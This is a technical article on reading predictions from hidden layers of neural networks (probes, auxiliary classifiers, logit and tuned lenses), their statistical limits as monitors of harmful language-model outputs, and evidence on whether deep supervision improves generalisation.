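# Intermediate-layer signals and auxiliary outputs as monitors of neural networks

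## Hidden layers, readouts and monitors

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through many arithmetic steps grouped into layers. Most users see only what comes out of the last layer, but anyone with access to the network can record the numbers that earlier layers produce and try to extract a prediction from them. Engineers have used such intermediate predictions to make deep networks easier to train and to save computation on easy inputs. They could also help with safety. If the middle layers of a language model contain a signal that a request is harmful, or that the answer being generated is wrong, an operator could act on it before the answer reaches anyone.

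Whether an intermediate layer can be used to monitor a network depends on how reliably its signals reflect the network's state. Some auxiliary outputs are also used in training, so they may change how well the network handles new data.

### How a layered network computes

Write h₀ for the input, as a list of numbers. Each layer computes its own list from the one before it:

hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

In the simplest case, fₖ multiplies hₖ₋₁ by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each entry of the result and replaces negative entries with zero. The resulting vector hₖ is the layer's *activation* for that input. Layers between the input and the output are called *hidden layers* because the training data contain inputs and correct answers but no target values for these layers.

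The output layer converts the last activation into an answer. In a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, it computes 1,000 scores, called logits, and then applies the softmax function, which rescales them into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. During training, a *loss* measures how far these probabilities are from the correct answer, and an algorithm works backwards from the output through every layer, adjusting each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In an ordinary network, the loss is measured only at the final output. If a simple classifier can also do well on the activations of a middle layer, that is a by-product of training.

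A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. Each layer k adds an update Fₖ to the token's vector hₖ, so that hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ). The update can also depend on the vectors of other tokens. After the last layer, the output layer converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the system picks the next token from those probabilities.

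### Three ways to get an output from the middle

An *auxiliary classifier* is an extra output that engineers attach to a hidden layer and train together with the network. Its loss joins the main one, usually with a smaller weight:

total loss = final loss + α × auxiliary loss

The backward pass therefore starts from two places, and training adjusts the layers below the auxiliary classifier to improve both its predictions and the final output. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) added two auxiliary classifiers to the image classifier GoogLeNet, with α set to 0.3, and discarded them after training. Training with losses at hidden layers is called *deep supervision*. Some systems keep the auxiliary classifiers in use and stop computing at the first one whose prediction is confident enough, which is called an *early exit*.

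A *probe* is also a small classifier on a hidden layer, but training it doesn't change the network. The researcher records the layer's activations, labels them with the property of interest and trains the classifier to predict the labels. If the network is still in training, the researcher blocks the probe's gradients from reaching it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Most probes are linear, meaning that they classify using weighted sums of the activation's values. A more powerful probe might compute the property itself from other information in the layer, so its success would reveal less about the network.

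A probe can predict something different from what the network predicts. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, with a probe on one of its layers that predicts parts of speech. In the paper's formal definition, the probe's score depends on the probe, the data used to fit and test it, the original model and the original model's training data, so a figure such as "90% accurate" never describes the model alone.

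The remaining method applies the model's own output layer to the activation of a middle layer, without adding a classifier. For language models this technique is called the *logit lens*. It is possible because a transformer's vectors have the same number of entries at every layer and each layer only adds to what came before. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that reading layer k this way amounts to setting all later updates to zero. However, training fits the output layer only to the final activation. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between scripts, therefore warns that the resulting probabilities can be poorly calibrated (out of line with how often the predictions come true), especially in early layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar caution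 about noise when it defines the method.

Belrose and colleagues' own remedy, the *tuned lens*, falls between a probe and the logit lens. They kept the model frozen and trained a small translator for each layer, which replaces hₖ with Aₖhₖ + bₖ before the output layer is applied. They chose the matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output, whether or not that output was correct.

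| Method | Does it change the model? | Does it have trained parameters of its own? | What did training fit it to predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary classifier | Yes, its errors alter the layers below it | Yes | Usually the same labels as the final output |
| Probe | No | Yes | Any property the researcher has labelled |
| Output layer applied early (logit lens) | No | No | The next token, from the final layer only |
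| Tuned lens | No | Yes, a translator for each layer | The model's own final output |

Applying any of these at each layer for the same input gives a *layer-wise readout*, a sequence of predictions that shows how the answer changes with depth.

The differences in the table affect how results should be interpreted. An auxiliary classifier helps shape the network it is trained with, so its accuracy is poor evidence about networks trained without one. When the logit lens returns nonsense, the layer may lack the information or may hold it in a form that the output layer cannot decode, and the lens cannot distinguish between the two. The last column matters most when the model is wrong. The answer from a probe fitted to true answers should then differ from the model's, while a perfect tuned lens will reproduce the model's mistake.

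### Overfitting and shift

Suppose a hospital trains a network to find fractures in X-rays. The network classifies 99% of its training images correctly but only 90% of new images from the same hospital. It has partly learned quirks of the training set, which is called *overfitting*, and the nine-point difference is its *generalisation gap*. The engineers retrain it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Accuracy falls to 96% on the training images and rises to 92% on new ones. Dropout has acted as a *regulariser*, a change to training that reduces overfitting but often makes the network fit the training data less closely. Then the hospital buys a different scanner, and accuracy drops to 78% because the new images differ from the ones the network learned from, which is called a *distribution shift*.

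A smaller gap is not always an improvement. If dropout had brought training accuracy to 91% and accuracy on new data to 88%, the gap would have shrunk from nine points to three, but the network would have become less accurate on new data. Claims that auxiliary classifiers regularise a network should therefore be supported by both the gap and the accuracy on new data.

Probes can also overfit. Alain and Bengio note that some early layers of a large image network produce a few million numbers per image, enough for a probe to fit its training labels whatever the layer contains. They consider measurements from such a probe meaningless, so they reduce the number of features before fitting. Distribution shift is another hazard, because a probe may be used on prompts very different from those it was fitted on, even if the model stays the same.

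### Thresholds and false alarms

A *monitor* is a rule that raises an alarm when a signal crosses a chosen *threshold*. The signal might be a probe's output or the depth at which a layer-wise readout settles on its answer. At a given threshold, the *true positive rate* is the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so judging a monitor requires both rates.

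Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance across all thresholds with the *AUROC*, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

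The AUROC does not account for how rare harmful cases are, which often determines whether a deployed monitor is usable. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges with a language model are harmful, a monitor that catches 90 of them at a false positive rate of 1% also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Under 1% of its roughly 10,090 alarms are then right. If the false positive rate is instead 0.05%, the monitor flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and about 15% of its alarms are right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless exchange in 11,000.

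In general, the share of alarms that are right is

(true positive rate × base rate) ÷ (true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 0.01%. Security engineers met the same problem long before language models. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued in 2000 that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is what limits a system for detecting break-ins to computers. Raising the true positive rate does little to help. If the monitor above caught all 100 harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 1%, still only about 1% of its alarms would be right.

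A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when harms are rare. Suppose a monitor scores 1% of harmless exchanges above every harmful one and the other 99% below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one harmful exchange also flags that top 1%, which is about 10,000 false alarms in the example. For rare harms, the true positive rate at a stated, very low false positive rate is more informative.

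One practical response is a *cascade*, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only some to a classifier that uses more. Suppose the first stage is the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate. It passes on about 10,090 exchanges, around 1% of the traffic. If the second stage keeps all 90 harmful exchanges and clears 95% of the harmless ones, about 500 false alarms remain, as many as a single monitor with a 0.05% false-alarm rate would produce. The second stage can use many times more compute per exchange because it runs on so few. It cannot recover the ten harmful exchanges that the first stage missed.

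### Present, used and predictive

Reports of a successful readout can support three different claims, and writers slide easily from one to another.

The weakest claim is that a layer contains the information, meaning that a classifier can recover some property from the activations on examples it was not trained on. Probing tests this directly, but it does not test whether the model uses the information to produce its output. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of probing, because the two are trained separately and the probe's score does not take the model's own task into account. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction between whether a model's activations contain information about later events in a story and whether that information shapes the text.

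To show that a network uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation, run the rest of the network and check whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both this test and a linear probe on a transformer that takes image patches as its tokens and counts the objects in a picture. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same kind of patch, but the replacement changed the answer. The study shows that mismatches between decodability and use can occur in both directions, but it gives little evidence of how common they are, because the network was small and the images were artificial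 ones of black squares and rectangles.

The third claim, that the reading *predicts* what the model will do, follows from neither of the other two. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value with 73.9% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the language model picked the wrong value from a set of candidates. Whenever the probe was correct on these trials, its reading therefore failed to predict the model's answer. A signal may also predict behaviour without contributing to it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

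Monitoring strictly requires only the third claim. If a reading reliably precedes harmful outputs, an operator can act on it without knowing whether the model uses the information. Evidence that the model does use it still has some value, because it is a reason to expect the prediction to hold under distribution shift. If the model computes its answer from the signal, the link should last as long as that computation does, whereas a mere correlation in the probe's training data may vanish when the data change.

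The labels used to train and test a probe also matter. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones detects a property of the statements. To find out whether it also predicts when the model lies or makes errors, researchers have to test it against a record of what the model did.

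## Formal arguments about what a hidden layer can reveal

Some limits on probes and auxiliary classifiers follow from mathematics alone and apply to any network. They concern how much a probe's score reveals about a layer and whether extra outputs at hidden layers should reduce overfitting.

### Less information, better predictions

The *mutual information* I(y; h) between a label y and an activation h is the average number of bits by which seeing h reduces uncertainty about y, for an observer with unlimited computing power. For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a photograph contains a lion, it is at most one bit. Each layer computes its activation only from the layer before, so it can discard information but cannot add any. The *data processing inequality* expresses this formally:

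I(y; hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(y; hₖ)

The same holds with the input x in place of the label y. In a transformer, hₖ must denote the vectors of all tokens together, because a single token's vector can gain information from other tokens.

Alain and Bengio began from this inequality, but their measurements seem to contradict it, since linear probes on the image classifier ResNet-50 made far fewer errors at deep layers than at shallow ones. They attribute this to the network rearranging information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal. The printout contains more information, but a person couldn't decode it quickly enough to run from the lion.

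A small example shows how both facts can hold at once. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is whether they match. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit. However, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, and if it has to give probabilities, its average log loss is never better than that of answering 50% every time. Now let the next layer compute

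u = max(0, a + b) and v = max(0, −a − b)

The sum u + v is 2 when a and b match and 0 when they don't, so a linear classifier can read the label without error. However, (u, v) retains only 1.5 of the two bits of information in the input (a, b), because both mismatched combinations produce (0, 0).

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. It starts from a *predictive family* V, the set of models that the reader of the activation may use, for example all linear classifiers. Each model f in V takes an activation h and returns a probability for every possible label. The definition then has three parts:

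- H_V(y | h) is the lowest average value of −log f[h](y) that any model in V can reach.
- H_V(y) is the lowest average when the models receive no activation.
- The *usable information* is I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

In the example, a linear reader has a loss of one bit both without the activation and when given (a, b), so the usable information is zero. When given (u, v), its loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is one bit. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader always be able to ignore the activation, which guarantees that usable information is never negative.

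If the family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the data processing inequality applies. If V is restricted, the inequality can fail, because computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message carries the same information as its plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but Xu and colleagues note that, until someone decrypts it, it has almost no usable information for a reader limited to ordinary language-processing models.

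Since usable information depends on the decoder, a failed linear probe cannot show that a layer lacks the information. The network's remaining layers form a much more powerful decoder than a linear probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

The 2026 paper also describes a conditional version, which measures how much usable information about y an activation gives a reader beyond what another variable provides. This is close to what a monitor's operator wants to know, because a probe that detects harmful requests from the activations adds little if a classifier that uses similar compute can detect the same requests from the text alone.

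### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Usable information is defined over all the data a probe could be given, but a researcher has only a sample. In a high-dimensional layer, a linear probe can fit the sample perfectly even if the labels are random. The engineer Thomas Cover calculated how often this happens. He proved the result in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, although it is usually dated to his 1965 journal article.

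Take N points in d dimensions. There are 2ᴺ ways to label each of them 0 or 1. A linear classifier with a bias (a constant added to its weighted sum) can fit a labelling if some flat boundary has all the 0s on one side and all the 1s on the other. Assume that the points are in *general position*, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. The number of labellings that the classifier can fit is then

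C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that fits the existing labels can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is the count for one dimension fewer:

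C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

A single point has two labellings, and applying this rule repeatedly from there gives the sum. In two dimensions, a line can fit all eight labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings a line cannot fit are those in which opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ, as in the example with a and b.

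The sum includes every labelling when N is at most d + 1, and exactly half of them when N = 2(d + 1). Reed and Marks (1999) show in *Neural Smithing* that the change between these regimes is abrupt in high dimensions. The shares below are for an activation with 4,096 entries, a common size in language models. The figures for 8,000 and 8,400 examples use a normal approximation to the sum.

| Training examples | Labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly |
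|---|---|
| 4,000 | All |
| 4,097 | All |
| 8,000 | About 98% |
| 8,194 | Exactly half |
| 8,400 | About 1% |

A probe trained on 4,000 examples can thus reach 100% training accuracy whatever the labels mean. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training labels would classify it differently. When there are no more examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so these 4,000 labels alone do not determine how the probe classifies any new activation. Even with ten examples per dimension, or 40,960 in all, about 11% of new points remain ambiguous for a randomly chosen labelling that a linear classifier can fit.

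Real probes usually do better than this, for reasons Cover explicitly left out of his analysis. Points of the same class tend to bunch together, and training algorithms tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. The count also assumes random labels. Reed and Marks point out that a flat boundary can divide two well-separated clusters no matter how many points they contain. Activations may also lie close to a surface with far fewer than 4,096 dimensions, which lowers the effective d.

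A probe trained on 4,000 examples may work well, but its training accuracy is not evidence that it does. Researchers have to test it on examples that weren't used to fit it. A probe fitted to coin flips would score about 50% on those, so a probe that scores 90% on 1,000 new examples has found a real pattern. The sampling error on that score is about two percentage points either way. Researchers can also refit the probe to arbitrary labels as a control.

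Limiting the size of the probe's weights is another protection. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between usable information in a sample and in the whole population. The bound grows with the ability of the family of predictors to fit random labels and, for typical families, shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. For linear predictors, their bound depends on the size of the weights, activations and labels, but does not depend explicitly on the number of dimensions.

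However, the guarantee is loose. With activations scaled to length 1, labels of ±1 and 4,000 examples, the formula allows an error of about 0.5 at 90% confidence. Usable information cannot exceed 0.5 (in natural-log units) in that setting, so the bound is uninformative with this many examples. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 400,000 examples.

Nonlinear probes need even more data than linear ones. Kowalczyk (1993), in *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks*, extended Cover's count to networks with hidden layers and found that their maximum capacity is two examples per weight, the same as for a single linear unit. A probe with 100 hidden threshold units on a 4,096-dimensional activation could therefore have a capacity of about 819,000 random examples.

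### Why supervising a hidden layer might help

An auxiliary classifier can overfit in the same way, but engineers hope that its effect on the layers below makes the whole network generalise better. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (Li, Zia and colleagues, 2018) gives one of the more explicit arguments that this happens.

One approach trains hidden layers to predict an *intermediate concept*, a coarser label that the final label determines. For example, an object labelled "cup" must be a container, but a container need not be a cup. Generalisation is measured by P, which is the share, by volume, of all weight settings fitting the training data that also do well on new data from the same source. P rises if supervising the concept removes settings that do badly on new data and keeps every one that does well.

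Their toy example has one hidden value. (The paper prints the two weights in the opposite order from the one that its hidden values require, which is corrected here.) The true rule is

hidden = max(0, x − 2), output = max(0, 3 × hidden − 7)

and the training data are x = 1, 2 and 3, for which the output is always 0. A network could instead learn

hidden = max(0, 3x − 1), output = max(0, hidden − 10)

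This rule also gives 0 for all three inputs, but at x = 5 it gives 4 where the true rule gives 2. If the training data also include the correct hidden values, 0, 0 and 1, the wrong rule no longer fits, because its hidden values are 2, 5 and 8.

The general argument needs four premises:

1. *Uniform search.* Training is equally likely to end at any setting of the weights that fits the training data.
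2. *Sufficient capacity.* The layers and output branches are large enough to represent any function the argument requires.
3. *Inherited accuracy.* A good prediction of the final label implies a good prediction of the concept.
4. *Early availability.* In every setting that solves the main task, some earlier layer already allows a branch to predict the concept. Li and colleagues derive this from sufficient capacity and inherited accuracy.

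Two propositions follow. First, P does not change if the concept's branch sits at the same depth as the main output or deeper. Any network that predicts "cup" can predict "container" by adding a step that converts one label to the other, so the extra requirement excludes no networks. Second, P is at least as high as before if the branch sits at some earlier depth. The extra requirement can only shrink the set of settings that fit the training data, and no right setting is lost because the concept is available early.

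The second proposition is weaker than it first appears because "at least as high" allows for no improvement, and the capacity premise makes that outcome likely. In the toy example, the wrong rule's hidden values 2, 5 and 8 are all different, so a sufficiently powerful branch could convert them to 0, 0 and 1, and supervision would not exclude the wrong rule. Supervision excludes it only if the branch is too weak to do the conversion, so the hidden layer must represent the concept in a form the branch can use. Real branches are limited in this way. Li and colleagues used an averaging step followed by one fully connected layer of 512 neurons.

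The assumption that training searches uniformly is also doubtful. Cover remarked that training tends to place boundaries midway between classes, which means the search favours some solutions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that large image networks often generalise well after fitting their training data closely, but attribute this to large datasets leaving few wrong solutions. The ratio P also has no meaning if the set of settings that fit the data has infinite volume, which can happen when the size of the weights has no limit. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, for example, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged, so the set can extend indefinitely.

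Inherited accuracy is easier to accept because it holds whenever the loss only records whether a label is right or wrong and the final label strictly determines the concept. But the paper's main application, locating points such as the corners of a windscreen on images of cars, does not have a strict hierarchy. Its concepts are, in order, the car's orientation, which points are visible, their 3D positions and their 2D positions. Li and colleagues concede that some of these steps are only approximate and that their result about order therefore does not strictly follow.

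They tested the order on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 fine and 20 coarse classes. Putting both labels at the last layer gave an error of 23.26%, against 23.31% with the fine label alone, which matches the first proposition. Moving the coarse label to layer 16 of 20 lowered the error to 22.46%, but this is weak evidence because the difference is under one point and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs.

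The results for cars contradict the first proposition, which predicts that a wrong order has no effect. With the whole order reversed, the network located only 25.6% of the 2D points correctly, compared with 85.0% in the intended order and 80.6% when all the supervision was at the final layer. A likely reason is that the reversal made an early layer produce the 2D positions, with few layers available to compute them, so the capacity premise did not hold. Swapping only the two middle concepts, which left the 2D output at the end, lowered accuracy by just half a percentage point.

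Ordinary auxiliary classifiers, including those in GoogLeNet, usually predict the same label as the final output, so the concept in this argument becomes the whole task. Li and colleagues point out that early layers must then solve the task by themselves, which restricts what the network can learn. Their case for better generalisation therefore gives little support to this design.

### A bound for networks that reconstruct their input

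In *Supervised autoencoders*, Le, Patterson and White (2018) studied a different extra output, trained to reconstruct the input. Their theorem covers a linear network with one hidden layer, h = Fx. The matrix Wₚ maps h to the prediction, and Wᵣ maps h to the reconstruction. Training minimises the sum of the two losses over t examples.

The proof uses *uniform stability*, which means that replacing one training example with another and retraining never changes the network's loss on any input by more than β. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved in 2002 that a small β limits the generalisation gap. Intuitively, a network that has memorised its examples will change a lot when one of them changes.

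Suppose that every new input is exactly a weighted sum of n representative training examples. The bound of Le and colleagues then simplifies to

β ≤ K × n / t

where K collects constants such as the steepness of the two losses. Doubling the training data halves the bound if n stays the same. For inputs with d entries, d linearly independent examples are enough to build any input, so n need not exceed d. The guarantee thus improves with the number of examples per dimension, as in Cover's count. A penalty on large weights gives the same 1/t rate, but Le and colleagues argue that reconstruction avoids shrinking every weight indiscriminately.

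The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that any change in the hidden layer that alters the prediction also alters the reconstruction. The reconstruction loss constrains the hidden layer, so under this assumption it also constrains the prediction. The assumption is reasonable for an output that has to reproduce the whole input, but less so for an auxiliary classifier with ten scores, which can stay the same while the hidden layer changes in ways that affect another output. The theorem also requires the extra loss to be strongly curved everywhere. Squared error meets this requirement, but the usual log loss for classifiers flattens out as predictions become confident.

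An earlier bound by Liu and colleagues covers auxiliary tasks more generally. Le and colleagues note that its numerator contains the number of auxiliary examples, which cancels the number of main examples when both tasks use the same data. More data would therefore not improve the bound for an auxiliary classifier trained on the same images as the main output.

Real networks also differ from the theorem's setting because they are nonlinear and retraining changes their output weights. The theorem compares the two versions of F with those weights fixed. Le and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, where the reconstruction loss usually helped. Their summary that the loss "never harms performance" slightly overstates their results, since it lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a point in one comparison on particle-physics data and did worse on small images when the hidden layer was small.

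### Inputs unlike the training data

The guarantees from Xu, Li, Le and their colleagues all concern new examples from the same source as the training data, and none limits the error after a distribution shift. Li and colleagues' car network, trained on computer-generated images, also worked on real photographs, but their propositions cannot explain this because P measures success only on data like the training set. A shift can also break a premise of Le and colleagues' theorem, because an input with a component that no training example has is not a weighted sum of training examples.

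More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect harmful requests using only English prompts, and one entry of the activation is 0 for every English prompt but not for French ones. The probe's weight on that entry never affects its scores on English prompts, so no amount of English training or test data can determine what the weight should be. Two probes that differ only in this weight will agree on every English prompt but may disagree on every French one. A penalty on large weights would set this weight to zero, but that is right only if the entry is unrelated to harm in French, which researchers cannot learn from English prompts.

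## Networks trained with and without auxiliary classifiers

Training runs are needed to find out whether auxiliary classifiers make a network generalise better, because formal arguments do not settle the question. The ideal experiment is to train the same network with and without them, keeping everything else the same. Researchers have published many comparisons for image classifiers since 2014, but several of the best-known ones also changed other things.

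### How the extra losses reach each layer

When a network has auxiliary classifiers at several hidden layers, training minimises the *joint loss*

total loss = final loss + α₁ × loss₁ + α₂ × loss₂ + …

where each α sets how much the errors of one auxiliary classifier count.

Suppose a network has nine layers, with auxiliary classifiers on layers 3 and 6. Layers 7 to 9 receive only the gradient of the final loss, because neither auxiliary prediction depends on them. Layers 4 to 6 also receive a gradient from the classifier on layer 6, and layers 1 to 3 receive gradients from all three outputs. The weights inside each auxiliary classifier receive only the gradient of that classifier's loss.

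These gradients can conflict. Take one weight in layer 2, and let both αs be 0.3. Suppose that a small increase in the weight changes the final loss at a rate of −0.02, the loss at layer 6 at a rate of +0.01 and the loss at layer 3 at a rate of +0.10. The final loss alone would lead training to raise the weight. The joint loss changes at a rate of

−0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = +0.013

so training lowers the weight instead. The classifier on layer 3 determines the direction, even though its loss counts for less than a third as much as the final one.

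Engineers wanted a strong signal in the early layers because of the *vanishing gradient* problem. Each layer rescales the gradient that passes through it. If every layer halves the gradient, it shrinks to about a millionth of its size after 20 layers, and the earliest layers barely learn. An auxiliary classifier gives the gradient a shorter path to the early layers. This would make the network easier to optimise. Papers on auxiliary classifiers often also claim regularisation, which is a separate benefit.

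### The first comparisons

GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights, most of them in nine blocks called Inception modules. Szegedy and colleagues attached auxiliary classifiers to the third and sixth modules, hoping to make the middle layers better at separating classes, strengthen the gradient and add some regularisation. Each classifier was a small network, with its own dropout, that predicted the same 1,000 classes as the final output.

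GoogLeNet won the 2014 competition on ImageNet, a collection with about 1.2 million training photographs. The correct class was missing from its five best guesses for 6.67% of the images, a measure called *top-5 error*. This result came from seven networks combined, and the 2014 version of the paper doesn't compare them with networks trained without auxiliary classifiers, so the win isn't evidence that the classifiers helped.

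In the same year, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, put forward a more thorough form of deep supervision, with a "companion" loss at each hidden layer. Each companion loss counts only while it is above a threshold γ:

contribution of a hidden layer = α × max(0, companion loss − γ)

Once a hidden layer separates the classes well enough, its auxiliary classifier stops influencing the network, and training concentrates on the final output.

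"Deeply-Supervised Nets" reported a network that made fewer errors than the best published results on four sets of small images. On MNIST, which has 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, its error was 0.39%, compared with 0.47% for Network in Network, the earlier design whose layers it adopted. That is a difference of eight images. The gap was wider on CIFAR100, at 34.57% against 35.68%. But the figures for Network in Network came from another team's training runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the companion losses.

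Lee and colleagues also trained their own networks on MNIST with and without companion losses. Both reached almost zero training error, but the network with companion losses made fewer test errors. Its advantage was larger with little data, and they report a 26% gain with 500 training images. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the companion losses, because the two networks also used different types of loss at their outputs.

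Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, measured gradients to decide where to attach the auxiliary classifier. They trained a network for 10 to 50 steps with only the final loss, then attached a classifier where the average gradient had fallen below 10⁻⁷. In a network with eight convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across an image), this was the fourth layer. The gradients in the first four layers then grew, as intended.

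The network with the auxiliary classifier had a *top-1 error* (the share of images for which its best guess was wrong) of 33.8% on ImageNet, against 34.7% for a baseline network with the same structure but no auxiliary classifier. The two networks also started from different weights, because Wang and colleagues first trained a shallower network and copied its weights into the baseline. They then trained the baseline for 80 passes through the data, compared with 65 for the other network. Their experiment compares two ways of getting a deep network to train, so the 0.9-point difference is not the effect of the auxiliary classifier alone.

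They describe deep supervision as a regulariser that leads to "better local minima", but finding a better minimum of the loss is an optimisation benefit. Their schedule for the auxiliary weight α also fits an optimisation benefit. The weight starts at 0.3, and the printed rule multiplies it by (1 − t/N) at pass t of N. If the rule is applied cumulatively, α falls below 0.01 after 20 of the 65 passes, so the auxiliary classifier would have little direct influence late in training, when overfitting is usually worst.

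### What Inception v3 changed

A year after GoogLeNet, part of the same team cast doubt on the original explanation for its auxiliary classifiers, which was that they relieved vanishing gradients. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced a successor, Inception v3, and compared training with and without an auxiliary classifier. The two accuracy curves looked almost identical until both networks were already accurate. The network with the auxiliary classifier pulled ahead only near the end of training, and levelled off at a slightly higher accuracy. If the classifier relieved vanishing gradients, that network should have learned faster from the start.

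Szegedy and colleagues also found that removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two auxiliary classifiers did not reduce the final accuracy. If these classifiers helped by training the early layers, the lower one should have been the more useful of the two. They concluded that this original hypothesis was probably wrong and that auxiliary classifiers act as regularisers.

The negative part of this conclusion is stronger than the positive part, though it may not apply to every network. Inception v3 uses *batch normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a deep network during training and makes it easier to train. The original GoogLeNet did not use it, so it may have had more gradient problems for an auxiliary classifier to reduce.

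The main evidence that auxiliary classifiers regularise the network is that the final output became more accurate when the auxiliary classifier contained batch normalisation or dropout. Both techniques can regularise a network, but they also change the gradients that the auxiliary classifier sends to the layers below. The paper does not report training errors that would show whether overfitting fell.

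Adding batch normalisation to the fully connected layer of the auxiliary classifier reduced top-1 error from 21.6% to 21.2%. The network with 21.6% error already had an auxiliary classifier with batch-normalised convolutions. Later papers sometimes mistakenly cite the 0.4-point reduction, the best-known result from these experiments, as the gain from having an auxiliary classifier at all. Szegedy and colleagues describe only a "slightly higher plateau" for networks with an auxiliary classifier compared with those without.

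### Regularisation or easier optimisation

A higher final accuracy cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but other measurements can.

| Measurement | Expected if auxiliary classifiers regularise | Expected if they ease optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test error side by side | Test error falls while training error stays level or rises | Both fall |
| Smaller training sets | The gain grows | The gain has no particular reason to grow |
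| Wrong labels in the training data | The network memorises fewer of them and loses less accuracy | The network may memorise them more easily and lose more accuracy |
| Deeper networks | The gain has no particular reason to grow | The gain grows, if vanishing gradients are the obstacle |

The MNIST networks of Lee and colleagues fit the regulariser explanation on the first measurement, because training error was near zero with or without auxiliary classifiers and only test error differed. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives a more detailed comparison of networks trained with the final loss only, with ordinary auxiliary classifiers, and with the paper's own method, DKS. DKS adds a term to the joint loss that pushes each classifier's class probabilities towards those of the others.

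On ImageNet, DKS produced the highest training error and the lowest test error of the three methods in networks of 18, 50 and 152 layers, as a regulariser should. It reduced the 18-layer network's top-1 error by 2.38 points, while ordinary auxiliary classifiers of the same design reduced it by 0.60, which suggests that much of the effect comes from DKS's extra agreement term.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) provide indirect evidence about the effect of data size in *Contrastive Deep Supervision*. They trained ResNet-50 with ordinary auxiliary classifiers on several datasets, as a baseline for their own method.

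| Training data | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75.30 | 75.37 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR100 | 77.81 | 78.96 | 1.15 |
| Bird species | 60.65 | 62.37 | 1.72 |
| Car models | 79.86 | 81.04 | 1.18 |
| Flower species | 87.52 | 88.54 | 1.02 |
| Dog breeds | 64.00 | 66.32 | 2.32 |
| Aircraft models | 74.07 | 74.49 | 0.42 |

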